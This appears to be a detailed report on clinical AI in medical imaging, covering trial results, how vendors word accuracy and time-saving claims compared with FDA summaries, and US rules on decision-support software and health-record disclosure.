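The largest of these trials, LungIMPACT, concerned lung cancer and used qXR, software from the Indian company Qure.ai. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff had requested at five NHS trusts in England. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays up the worklist for immediate reporting. On the other days, radiologists could still see its findings but read the X-rays in the usual order.

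| Median time from the X-ray | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the original X-ray, which could have hidden an effect. But among CT scans done within 14 days, which were more likely to be related, the median wait was 8 days in both groups.

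Reporting the X-ray is a small part of the path to a diagnosis. Prioritisation saved 13 hours, about 1% of the median 46 days to diagnosis. Patients would barely have noticed even if their diagnosis had come 13 hours sooner, and they still had to wait for a CT scanner and a clinic appointment. An earlier study by some of the same researchers changed those steps too. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious findings for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. In LungIMPACT, only 172 patients had a CT scan on the same day, 88 with prioritisation and 84 without.

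Radiologists had the software's findings in both groups, so the trial tested only the effect of changing the order of their work, not whether the software helped them find more cancers. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals in this setting should not use the prioritisation feature, because it adds complexity and cost without speeding up diagnosis.

### Installation, checking and cost

Installing the software, training staff and dealing with its mistakes all take work. In the Houston trial, each hospital's stroke team held weekly meetings with Viz.ai's staff, who also adjusted the scanning protocols and spent two days on site before the alerts went live. When Google's mammography system ran at 12 NHS sites without affecting care, its scores differed enough from those on earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. Without recalibration, the system could have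 flagged more or fewer cases than the sites expected, which would have changed their workload.

Checking the software's results can take even more time than installing it. In LungIMPACT, the software and the radiology report disagreed about 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing to act on in 81%. At one minute each, these reviews would take about 440 hours. The reviews were part of the research, and radiologists said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly, so routine use would take less time. But a hospital that skipped such reviews would miss the useful findings in the other 19%.

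Few hospitals have published a full account of what they spent and saved. Woznitza and colleagues cite an evaluation of a different chest X-ray program at a Scottish hospital, where the mean time to lung cancer treatment fell from 58 days to 51 but the cost rose by £3.59 per X-ray. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process, so the software alone didn't account for the faster treatment or the extra cost. At LungIMPACT's rate of about six cancers per 1,000 X-rays, £3.59 per X-ray would be roughly £600 for each cancer diagnosed.

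The financial saving can be small, as a rough calculation shows. With the reading times assumed earlier for MASAI, AI-supported screening saves about 47 seconds of radiologists' time per woman, which is worth about £1.30 if that time costs £100 an hour. A programme that paid more than this per mammogram for the licence, installation and upkeep would lose money on reading alone. It might still be worthwhile for the additional cancers it found, or because there were no more radiologists to hire.

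## How are accuracy and efficiency claims worded?

Hospitals often first learn of a diagnostic product through a few percentages in a press release or brochure. The percentages may be correct and still leave out most of what a buyer needs to know. A careful reader would ask:

- What did the maker compare the software with? Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that DeepHealth's software for spine scans cuts reporting time by 17% compared with a resident (a doctor still training in the specialty) working without AI. An experienced radiologist is probably faster to begin with, and might save less.
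- Which patients and clinicians took part? Software that finds large tumours in a specialist hospital may miss small ones in a screening programme.
- What unit is the figure in? If sensitivity rises from 80% to 88%, a maker can call that 8 percentage points, a relative gain of 10%, or 40% fewer missed cancers.
- How uncertain is the figure? A small study can show a large improvement by chance, so a claim needs a confidence interval. Wording such as "up to 94% sensitivity", also from the spine product, gives only the best result.
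- What was the clinician doing? If radiologists read every image in full during the test, the result doesn't apply to radiologists who skip some.

### DeepHealth's three figures

On July 30, 2026, DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the US imaging company RadNet, announced that the FDA had cleared its software for breast ultrasound. The software draws a box around a suspicious lesion, describes its shape and other features, grades it on the BI-RADS scale and drafts a report. In *DeepHealth Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound*, Axente (2026), DeepHealth's communications director, reports more than 98% accuracy in locating lesions, an 8% improvement in sensitivity for cancer, and a 37% reduction in radiologists' interpretation time. A footnote attributes all three results to "data on file" from a reader study that the company submitted to the FDA.

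The FDA has published a summary of that study under clearance number K260303. See-Mode, the DeepHealth company that makes the software, wrote the summary, so neither account is independent of the company. Sixteen US radiologists read ultrasound images from 589 women twice, a month apart, once with the software and once without. Every woman had a lesion, and 290 of the lesions (49%) were malignant.

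The radiologists located 98.7% of the lesions with the software and 93.3% without it, an improvement of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 11.8). A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the experts' box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. Axente says the software helps physicians with the "presence or absence" of lesions, but every woman in the study had a lesion, so the study couldn't measure how often the software marks a spot in a breast that has none.

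The sensitivity claim matches the summary, which gives an increase of 8.0% (4.6 to 12.9). But specificity fell by 4.4% (0.9 to 8.1), which the announcement omits. Neither document gives the starting levels, but the summary's predictive values imply that sensitivity rose from about 86% to 94% and specificity fell from about 58% to 54%, so the 8% is in percentage points.

The summary also estimates the results for a more realistic population, in which 10% of patients have cancer. For 1,000 such patients, they would be roughly as follows:

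| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, out of 100 | 86 | 94 |
| Cancers missed | 14 | 6 |
| Benign lesions flagged, out of 900 | 370 | 410 |

Radiologists would find about eight more cancers and wrongly flag about 40 more benign lesions. See-Mode defends this trade-off by arguing that sensitivity rose nearly twice as much as specificity fell, and that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. Many doctors would agree with the second point, but the first is misleading because there are nine benign lesions for every cancer.

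Radiologists also found some of the extra cancers by calling more lesions suspicious, which they could do without software. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a lesion suspicious, rose only from 0.893 to 0.909. The study's main measure rose more, from 0.824 to 0.897, but it also required radiologists to place the box correctly. Most of that gain therefore came from more accurate box placement rather than better judgement about which lesions were cancer. In a larger test of 972 cases, the software alone had a sensitivity of 94.7% and a specificity of 51.4%. Radiologists who used it had similar figures, so they may largely have followed its advice.

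The 37% saving may be real, but the summary gives no reading times, and outsiders can't tell whether the figure is a mean or a median, how much it varied among radiologists, or how long a reading took without the software. A 37% saving would be 67 seconds on a three-minute reading and 22 seconds on a one-minute reading. The study also measured how accurately radiologists described each lesion with and without the software. If they had to enter every feature by hand without the software, but only check its entries when using it, part of the saving came from spending less time on a form. A clinic where radiologists dictate short reports might save less.

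The announcement also quotes a RadNet medical director, who expects shorter examinations and ultimately better patient outcomes. The summary has no data on either.

News reports left out more of the context. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth lands FDA nod for breast ultrasound AI software* repeats the three figures but omits the number of patients, the radiologists' results without the software, and the loss of specificity. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Software from DeepHealth*, reports the 98% accuracy as 98% sensitivity for locating lesions. That is defensible, since every case contained a lesion, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the sensitivity for cancer, which was about 94%.

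A fuller version of the accuracy claim would not be much longer: "In a test where half the lesions were malignant, radiologists using the software caught about 8 more of every 100 cancers and wrongly flagged about 4 more of every 100 benign lesions."

### How prevalence changes a claim

Makers have good reason to use test sets in which many patients have the disease, since they then need fewer patients overall. If 10% of patients had cancer, DeepHealth would have needed about 2,900 patients to include 290 cancers. But how often a flag is right depends on the disease's prevalence, which is the share of patients who have it.

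Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a test set of 1,000 people, half of whom have the disease, it flags 450 of the 500 with the disease and 50 of the 500 without it, so 450 of its 500 flags are correct, or 90%. Now suppose a screening programme uses the same test on 10,000 people, of whom 6 in 1,000 have the disease. It flags 54 of the 60 with the disease and 994 of the 9,940 without it, so 54 of its 1,048 flags are correct, or about 5%.

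In general, with prevalence *p*:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The table applies this to the same test, and adds how often the absence of a flag is right (the negative predictive value).

| Prevalence | How often a flag is right | How often no flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 2% | 16% | 99.8% |
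| 0.6% | 5% | 99.9% |

DeepHealth's software also has a lower positive predictive value when prevalence is lower. When it worked alone, 61.4% of the lesions it flagged in the test set were malignant. According to the summary, this figure would be 17.8% at a prevalence of 10%.

When few patients have a disease, a high proportion of a tool's negative results will be correct even if the tool is poor, and makers can quote that proportion. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026) estimates that more than 99.8% of the trial's examinations that Transpara rated low-risk were free of cancer. But only 420 of the 53,043 women in the AI group had cancer, so a "low-risk" label given out at random would have been right 99.2% of the time. Transpara's score was still informative, and buyers can see this better by comparing the estimated cancer rates, which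 were below 2 in 1,000 for those rated low-risk and about 8 in 1,000 for the whole group.

### How "non-inferior" became a "reduction"

In the MASAI trial, the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support than with standard double reading. This shows that AI support was no worse within a preset margin, but not that it prevents these cancers. In their abstract in *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues call the result non-inferior and give a p-value of 0.41. If AI support made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The difference was about one fewer interval cancer per 4,800 women screened, or 0.2 fewer per 1,000. The confidence interval runs from about 0.6 fewer per 1,000 to 0.3 more.

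Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, used stronger words. The headline of its *MASAI RCT* (2026) claims a "12% reduction in interval cancer rate using Transpara". The text below calls the result a "noninferior reduction", which conflates two different findings. In April, the company described the result in a table as "a descriptive 12% reduction", but still opened the page by stating that Transpara had contributed to a 12% reduction.

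The company also highlighted 27% fewer "aggressive" interval cancers (those outside the slower-growing luminal A subtype), with 43 in the AI group and 59 in the control group. A rough calculation gives a confidence interval from about 51% fewer to 8% more, so this difference could also be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively in their results, but in their conclusion they list fewer cancers with unfavourable characteristics among the trial's favourable outcomes without noting that the comparison was descriptive.

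Some errors favoured the maker, but ScreenPoint understated its own result. It wrote that sensitivity was "6.7% higher", when sensitivity had risen by 6.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 9%.

Independent commentators also treated the 12% reduction in interval cancers as established. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), a Barcelona radiologist with no declared conflicts of interest called it a clinically relevant improvement. A single AuntMinnie article reported in its headline that AI found more interval cancers, in its opening that AI reduced them by 12%, and later that the numbers were comparable. HealthDay kept the trial's wording in its headline, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

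ScreenPoint did not need to overstate the result. It could have said that radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers at screening, and that the trial ruled out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers.

### Do claims match the clearances and the evidence?

Few researchers have compared marketing with regulatory documents on a large scale. In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) examined 119 software-heavy devices that the FDA cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. They rated 15 (12.6%) as discrepant, because their marketing used AI terms but their clearance summaries didn't mention AI and the FDA's list of AI devices didn't include them. They rated another 8 (6.7%) as contentious, because their marketing only hinted at AI with words such as "smart".

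The remaining 96 devices were consistent, but for 52 of them neither the summary nor the marketing mentioned AI. Of the 67 devices whose summary or marketing mentioned or hinted at AI, 15 (22%) were discrepant. One of the 15 was NovaGuide 2, a brain ultrasound system advertised with the phrase "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics".

In AuntMinnie's *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech*, Aphinyanaphongs suggested that the two may differ because the people who write the marketing don't talk to those who prepare the FDA submission, or because a company is trying to attract funding. The study tested only whether a product was sold as AI, not whether claims about accuracy or time were true. DeepHealth's announcement would have passed that test, since the clearance summary describes machine learning at length.

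Two papers titled *Artificial intelligence in radiology* examined the published evidence for products on the European market. The first (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 CE-marked products. The second (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 173 products on sale in March 2023 and found that 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper, leaving about 59 with none.

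Many of those papers measured only whether the software worked or how accurate it was on its own. Only 31% of products had evidence on anything further, such as whether radiologists did better with the software, whether treatment changed, or what it cost. Of the papers published since the earlier review, 45% were independent of the maker. A product without a paper may still have evidence, because current EU rules require makers to give clinical evidence to obtain a CE mark, but that evidence isn't public, so buyers can't check it.

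The count also predates the published results of MASAI and PRAIM. A newer review from the same group covers 16 products for lung cancer screening. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* reports that high-level clinical evidence for them was still limited.

US figures look worse. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) covers devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, the researchers could link only 34 of them (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Three of those 34 had trials that measured outcomes such as death or readmission. These counts are probably too low, because the method could miss a trial whose registration doesn't name the product.

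### Sold as saving work, labelled for full review

Some products are advertised as reducing work but labelled with instructions for the clinician to check everything. Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *How AI should be used in radiology*, collected the intended use statements of 139 CE-marked products. Fifty-six contained disclaimers, 13 of which contradicted the product's own claim. For example, one chest X-ray tool lists and locates suspected abnormalities, but its makers state that it is not for use as a diagnostic device. Only 29 of the 139 statements specified which patients the product was for.

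ScreenPoint's April page has a similar tension. It describes a Spanish trial in which Transpara classed low-risk examinations as normal without a radiologist reading them, which cut the workload by 63.6%. The company suggests this approach could bring "significant workload benefits" in the United States. A note at the end states that Transpara is a concurrent reading aid, that any use without a reader is investigational, and that the page doesn't promote such use. The main text does acknowledge that the FDA has not cleared this use and that US clinics have no second reader to drop.

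It also suggests that radiologists could review low-risk examinations more quickly. A radiologist who did so would still interpret every mammogram, as the label requires, but would be less likely to notice a cancer that the software had scored low. The radiologist would probably be blamed for missing the cancer, while the maker would be credited with the time saved.

DeepHealth announced that its software "automates cancer detection and reporting", but the software is cleared to assist physicians, who must review and approve each report. The claim and the clearance can be compatible, because drafting a report saves typing even if the radiologist examines every image in full. To check whether they are, a hospital could ask if the time saving and the accuracy figures come from the same reading sessions, and if the radiologists in those sessions checked the images as the label requires.

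### Why makers go beyond the clearance summary

Makers have some reason to publish their own figures, because clearance summaries often contain very little. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The summaries gave a sample size for only 46.7% of them and patient demographics for 4.5%. See-Mode's summary gives both, which is more than most do, but a manager can't use an AUC to plan staffing.

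Buyers want to know how many hours a product will save and whether that will pay for the licence. Antonissen and colleagues list an unclear return on investment among the barriers to adoption. Stogiannos, Skelton and colleagues (2025) surveyed 83 people who worked for companies that make or sell such software for *Vendors’ perspectives on AI implementation in medical imaging and oncology*. Respondents named the business case as one of the main aids to adoption and one of the main obstacles. Of the 64 who answered a question about what stops them from meeting customers' expectations, 22 chose the lack of a clear business case.

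A maker under this pressure will naturally lead with a figure like 37%. The maker could make the figure useful by publishing the average reading time with and without the software, the confidence interval, and the radiologists' tasks in each session. A hospital could then compare those times with its own.

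## When does human review keep software outside US device regulation?

The FDA reviewed DeepHealth's reader study because the company's ultrasound software is legally a medical device. Some other decision support software can be sold without FDA review because clinicians review its advice instead. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain software from the definition of a device, on condition that clinicians can check the basis of its advice and do not have to rely mainly on it.

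The exemption applies to each function of a product separately, so one program can contain both regulated and unregulated parts. Congress excluded any software that meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of device. It also let the health secretary end the exemption for a particular function, after public comment, if the secretary finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

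### The four criteria

Software must meet all four of the Act's criteria to be exempt. The examples below come from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document that explains how the agency interprets the Act.

| Criterion | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals: the software does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor | Suggests follow-up from a radiologist's written report of low bone density | Measures a suspected nodule on a CT scan |
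| Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints information about the patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | Matches a patient's diagnosis to current treatment guidelines | Proposes a diagnosis from information that nobody can trace to accepted sources |
| Advice to a professional: it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
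| Independent review: it lets the professional check the basis of the advice, so that they need not rely mainly on it | Ranks cancer drugs, supplies the full studies and shows which ones best match the patient | Ranks depression treatments without the full studies or the best matches |

The FDA does not state which criterion the untraceable information fails, but the medical information criterion fits best.

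The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, signals or patterns, which rules out most diagnostic AI. Transpara, Viz LVO and IDx-DR all analyse images, so they are devices however carefully a clinician reviews their results. The form of the data can matter more than its content. Software that finds a lesion on a mammogram is a device, but software that uses the words "a BI-RADS category 4 lesion is present" from a radiologist's report may be exempt. Similarly, the FDA counts a single blood glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

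### What the clinician must be able to check

For software that works from text and numbers, the exemption usually depends on independent review. The FDA recommends that the developer give the clinician four kinds of information:

- What the software is for, which professionals should use it, and for which patients. A doctor can then notice that a tool meant for adults is giving advice about a child.
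- Which inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be.
- How the developer built and tested the algorithm, in plain language. This includes the general approach (such as a statistical model or machine learning), the data, and the results of clinical studies. The clinician should be able to judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own, whether the developer tested the algorithm on separate data, and for which groups its performance is unknown or varies widely.
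- What the software knows and doesn't know about the patient in question, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and clearly states its purpose and the users and patients it is meant for. The FDA still considers it a device, because the doctor can't tell which information the program used, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the advice. Suppose it recommends only routine screening for a woman whose mother and sister had breast cancer. A doctor who doesn't know whether the program considered the family history can't tell whether the advice is sound.

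Developers can satisfy the criterion in other ways, and the FDA notes that some may need usability tests to find out whether their approach works. But the criterion in the Act depends on what the software is *intended* to enable. A developer can decide for itself that its product qualifies and does not have to show that clinicians actually check the advice.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing the September 2022 version. It reissued the guidance on January 29, and the only change was to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions on two pages.

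Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA has loosened its policy. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* emphasises the new room for innovation.

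The largest change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), such software failed the criterion on advice to a professional, because the FDA thought it directed the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. Software that gave a risk score for a specific disease failed too. The 2026 guidance keeps that interpretation but adds an exception. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could reverse this policy without a new law.

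| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis |
| One recommended antibiotic | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Long-term risk of a heart attack or similar event | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
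| Risk of such an event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
| Sepsis alarm | Device | Device |
| Marks on a mammogram | Device | Device |

The FDA also relaxed what developers should disclose. In 2022 it asked for plain-language background on the algorithm's logic or methods. It now asks for a summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods, and advises developers not to overload clinicians with information. It still asks for the data and the validation results. Inputs no longer have to be information that clinicians normally discuss, as long as accepted sources support their relevance.

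In 2022, time-critical software failed both the criterion on advice to a professional and the criterion on independent review. It now fails only the one on independent review, but failing one criterion is still enough to make it a device and to rule out the exception for single answers.

The FDA's discussion of automation bias moved to the independent review criterion as well. In 2022 the agency argued that clinicians might accept a single answer more readily than one from a list. It has dropped that argument, which later evidence did not support. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong first choice more often when it came with four alternatives. The FDA now stresses that urgency worsens automation bias because the clinician has too little time to consider other information.

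The texts therefore support Covington and Cooley's view that the legal boundary hardly moved. But Katten is right that the change matters in practice to some developers. A company with a non-urgent risk score based on ordinary medical records can now sell it without FDA clearance, as long as doctors can review the basis for the score. Nothing has changed for companies with imaging software or emergency alarms.

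### Long-term risk and risk in the next 24 hours

To show why time matters, the FDA gives the example of software that predicts cardiovascular events. The software uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of BNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain.

Suppose a program reports that a patient has an 18% risk of an event in the next ten years. The doctor can ask whether the smoking history is up to date, measure the blood pressure again, and find out whether the developer tested the program on similar patients. If the program used an old weight, the doctor can correct it and recalculate the risk before the next appointment. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software like this.

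The FDA still regulates the program as a device if it uses the same inputs to predict an event in the next 24 hours. Suppose this version wrongly reports a low risk. The doctor has to decide immediately whether to send the patient home, and may have no time to investigate the program's inputs or validation and no later appointment at which to discover the mistake.

The FDA does not set a cut-off between 24 hours and "long-term". Its examples of software that can avoid enforcement include a tool that estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant, to help patients and doctors plan before surgery. But it regulates software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily measurements. How soon the doctor must decide seems to matter more than how far ahead the software predicts.

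However, even with the extra time for review, the FDA would regulate the long-term program again if its developer added genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction.

### The dispute over urgency and single answers

Developers argue that Congress meant to exempt more software from device regulation, and that the FDA added its own conditions. *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* (McCarty, 2022) reports that the regulatory attorney Brad Thompson attacked the agency for introducing "time-critical decision making". Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that the 2022 guidance departed unacceptably from the Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

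None of the four criteria mentions urgency, but the Act requires that clinicians can independently review the basis of the advice, and they need time to do that. The FDA's position on urgent software is therefore easier to defend now that the agency bases it only on the independent review requirement.

The developers had a stronger case against regulating software because it gave only one recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, a developer whose software correctly identified the only suitable drug could avoid regulation by adding less suitable ones, which would not have made patients safer.

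The new exception applies when only one option is clinically appropriate, but a doctor can't know this without considering the alternatives. If the software overlooks an allergy that a nurse recorded in a free-text note, it may present a dangerous antibiotic as the only appropriate choice, and the doctor will see no other option that might prompt a second look. In the FDA's antibiotic example, the software recommends one drug based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. This fits the exception awkwardly, because more than one drug is often reasonable for an infection.

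### Can a clinician check a language model's answer?

The FDA accepts that exempt software may use AI and machine learning, but it doesn't identify any of its examples as a language model. A model that reads a patient's notes and suggests several treatments to a doctor could meet the first three criteria fairly easily. Its exemption would then depend on whether the doctor can review the basis of the suggestions.

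The "basis" for a recommendation could mean either the evidence for it or the process that produced it. In the FDA's cancer drug example, the two are nearly the same. The program searches a database of studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, then ranks the drugs by the reported results. A doctor with enough time could read the studies and repeat the comparison.

A language model calculates its answer using billions of learned values, and no doctor can follow that calculation. It can also cite a guideline that played no part in producing the answer. The doctor can still usefully check whether the guideline supports the advice. But this check won't show that the model didn't account for the patient's kidney disease, or that a newer guideline recommends something else. To find those omissions, the doctor has to reread the record and search the literature.

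Validation results are also harder to use for a general-purpose model. If a program only ranks drugs for one type of cancer, a doctor can learn roughly what to expect from a study of that task. But a general-purpose model answers thousands of different questions, and a doctor can infer little about its accuracy on rare infections from its accuracy on heart failure.

A language model with a narrow task could plausibly meet the independent review criterion if it displayed the facts it took from the patient's record, linked each recommendation to its source and came with a relevant validation study. A general chatbot that answers without sources would have great difficulty meeting it.

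Clinicians may not review an answer thoroughly even when they can, as the 2025 Lahore trial suggests. Time pressure would probably make this worse. If checking the sources for each answer takes two minutes, a doctor who asks 30 questions a day needs an hour to check them all, and a doctor who bought the tool to save time is unlikely to do that.

Before sale, a developer could test whether clinicians check a tool's recommendations by planting wrong ones and counting how often clinicians open the sources under realistic time limits. A hospital could also plant wrong recommendations, using hidden test cases. The FDA suggests usability testing, which could include such a study but doesn't have to.

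### The health-record disclosure rule

Another federal rule gave clinicians some of the information they would need for a review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified systems to qualify for some Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

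In January 2024, ONC issued the HTI-1 rule, which required developers of certified systems to disclose "source attributes" for decision support tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives a deadline of December 31, 2024. For predictive tools, the attributes included the intended use, uses to avoid, training data, external validation and performance measures. Developers had to let users open a plain-language description from within the record system. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

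ONC's HTI-5 final rule of October 28, 2026, removes all the source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on December 28, so the old requirements were still formally in force in early December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still dropped the AI disclosure requirements.

ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* says that for the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the disclosures. Less than two years earlier, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had urged clinicians to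 tell their managers and developers to show them the source attributes.

Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change leaves them to vet AI tools alone, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) warned in August that without the disclosures, generative AI tools would operate in a regulatory blind spot while still making things up at measurable rates. It proposed keeping the disclosures in machine-readable form and combining them with continuous monitoring. This would partly answer ONC's complaint, because a hospital's safety team could use the information even if individual doctors never opened it.

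ONC's reason for abolishing the disclosures also casts doubt on the Cures Act exemption. If most clinicians ignore an account of how a tool was built and tested, giving them one will not make them review the tool's advice. The reports suggest that Congress and the FDA should not assume clinicians will use information just because they have it. The reports don't prove that clinicians review nothing, since a doctor might skip the general description but still check the facts about a particular patient.

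Developers who want the exemption still have a reason to follow the FDA's recommendations on disclosure. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which the government could propose before the end of 2026. Until then, hospitals that want the same information about other predictive tools will have to require it in their contracts.

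## What must a maker show the FDA before sale?

Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption for decision support, so its maker needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The evidence the maker has to supply depends first on the device's risk class, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025). Class I devices need only meet general rules, such as those on registration and labelling. Class II devices must also meet special controls, requirements the FDA writes for one type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval. Most imaging AI is in class II, so the special controls largely determine what a maker has to test.

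### Evidence for each kind of imaging software

Diagnostic software helps a radiologist judge a lesion, so its maker must show that it improves the performance of the people reading the images (section 892.2060 of the federal rules, in the eCFR). For triage software, which gets urgent scans to a clinician sooner, section 892.2080 (reproduced by FindLaw) requires evidence of "effective triage", such as a shorter time before a clinician reviews the flagged scans.

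| Software | What the maker must show | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (892.2070) | Readers perform better with it | Reader study |
| Diagnosis (892.2060) | Readers perform better with it | Reader study |
| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | Readers perform better with it | Reader study |
| Triage (892.2080) | Clinicians review urgent scans sooner | Accuracy, plus a comparison of times |

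Makers of all four types must also report standalone accuracy, meaning how often the software is right with no clinician involved. DeepHealth ran both a standalone test and a reader study for its breast ultrasound software. In a reader study alone, skilled radiologists could make up for weak software, so its errors might go unnoticed. A standalone test can't show whether radiologists would ignore the software even when it is good.

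For diagnostic and triage software, the test set must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or images from a particular type of scanner, to estimate accuracy in each. This can take many more cases than estimating overall accuracy alone. If a program finds 18 of 20 tumours on one brand of scanner, its sensitivity there is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If it finds 180 of 200 there, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%.

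Neither section sets a minimum sensitivity or improvement, so the FDA's reviewers must judge whether the results are good enough. The maker of diagnostic software must also describe in the labelling how radiologists should read images with it, because the evidence applies only to radiologists who read that way. For software that both detects and diagnoses, the eCFR lists users' experience among the factors by which the maker should break down its results. This requirement is useful because wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists most in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

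### Viz.ai's stroke software

The triage rule began with ContaCT, Viz.ai's stroke alert software. The FDA granted ContaCT's De Novo request in 2018, which also opened the quicker 510(k) route to later triage software. The FDA (2020) then added this new type of device to federal regulations.

Viz.ai tested its software's accuracy on 300 scans from past patients, comparing the results with those of two neuroradiologists. The FDA's decision summary, copied in Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS*, gives a sensitivity of 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2 to 92.5) and a specificity of 89.6% (95% confidence interval 83.7 to 93.9). If the true sensitivity were at the bottom of its interval, the software would miss about 19 of every 100 blockages instead of 12.

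Viz.ai compared notification times using radiology reports from 85 of the 300 cases, at two sites, according to Innolitics. The 44 correct alerts came after an average of 7.3 minutes, about 51 minutes before the usual notification.

Trade coverage in Imaging Technology News (2018) gave slightly better figures: 90% for both sensitivity and specificity, and a median alert time of under 6 minutes. Rounding the sensitivity up to 90% understates the number of missed blockages by about two in every 100. The two alert times are compatible, because a few slow alerts raise a mean more than a median.

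### What clearance leaves open

In the FDA's announcement, an official said only that the software *could* benefit patients by reducing the time to treatment, and that faster treatment *may* limit a stroke. Viz.ai had not measured either effect. When researchers later tested the software at four Houston-area hospitals, treatment began about 11 minutes sooner, far less than the 51 minutes in Viz.ai's comparison. Differences between the hospitals and patients may explain some of the gap, but an alert also doesn't speed up many of the later steps, such as preparing the patient and the operating team.

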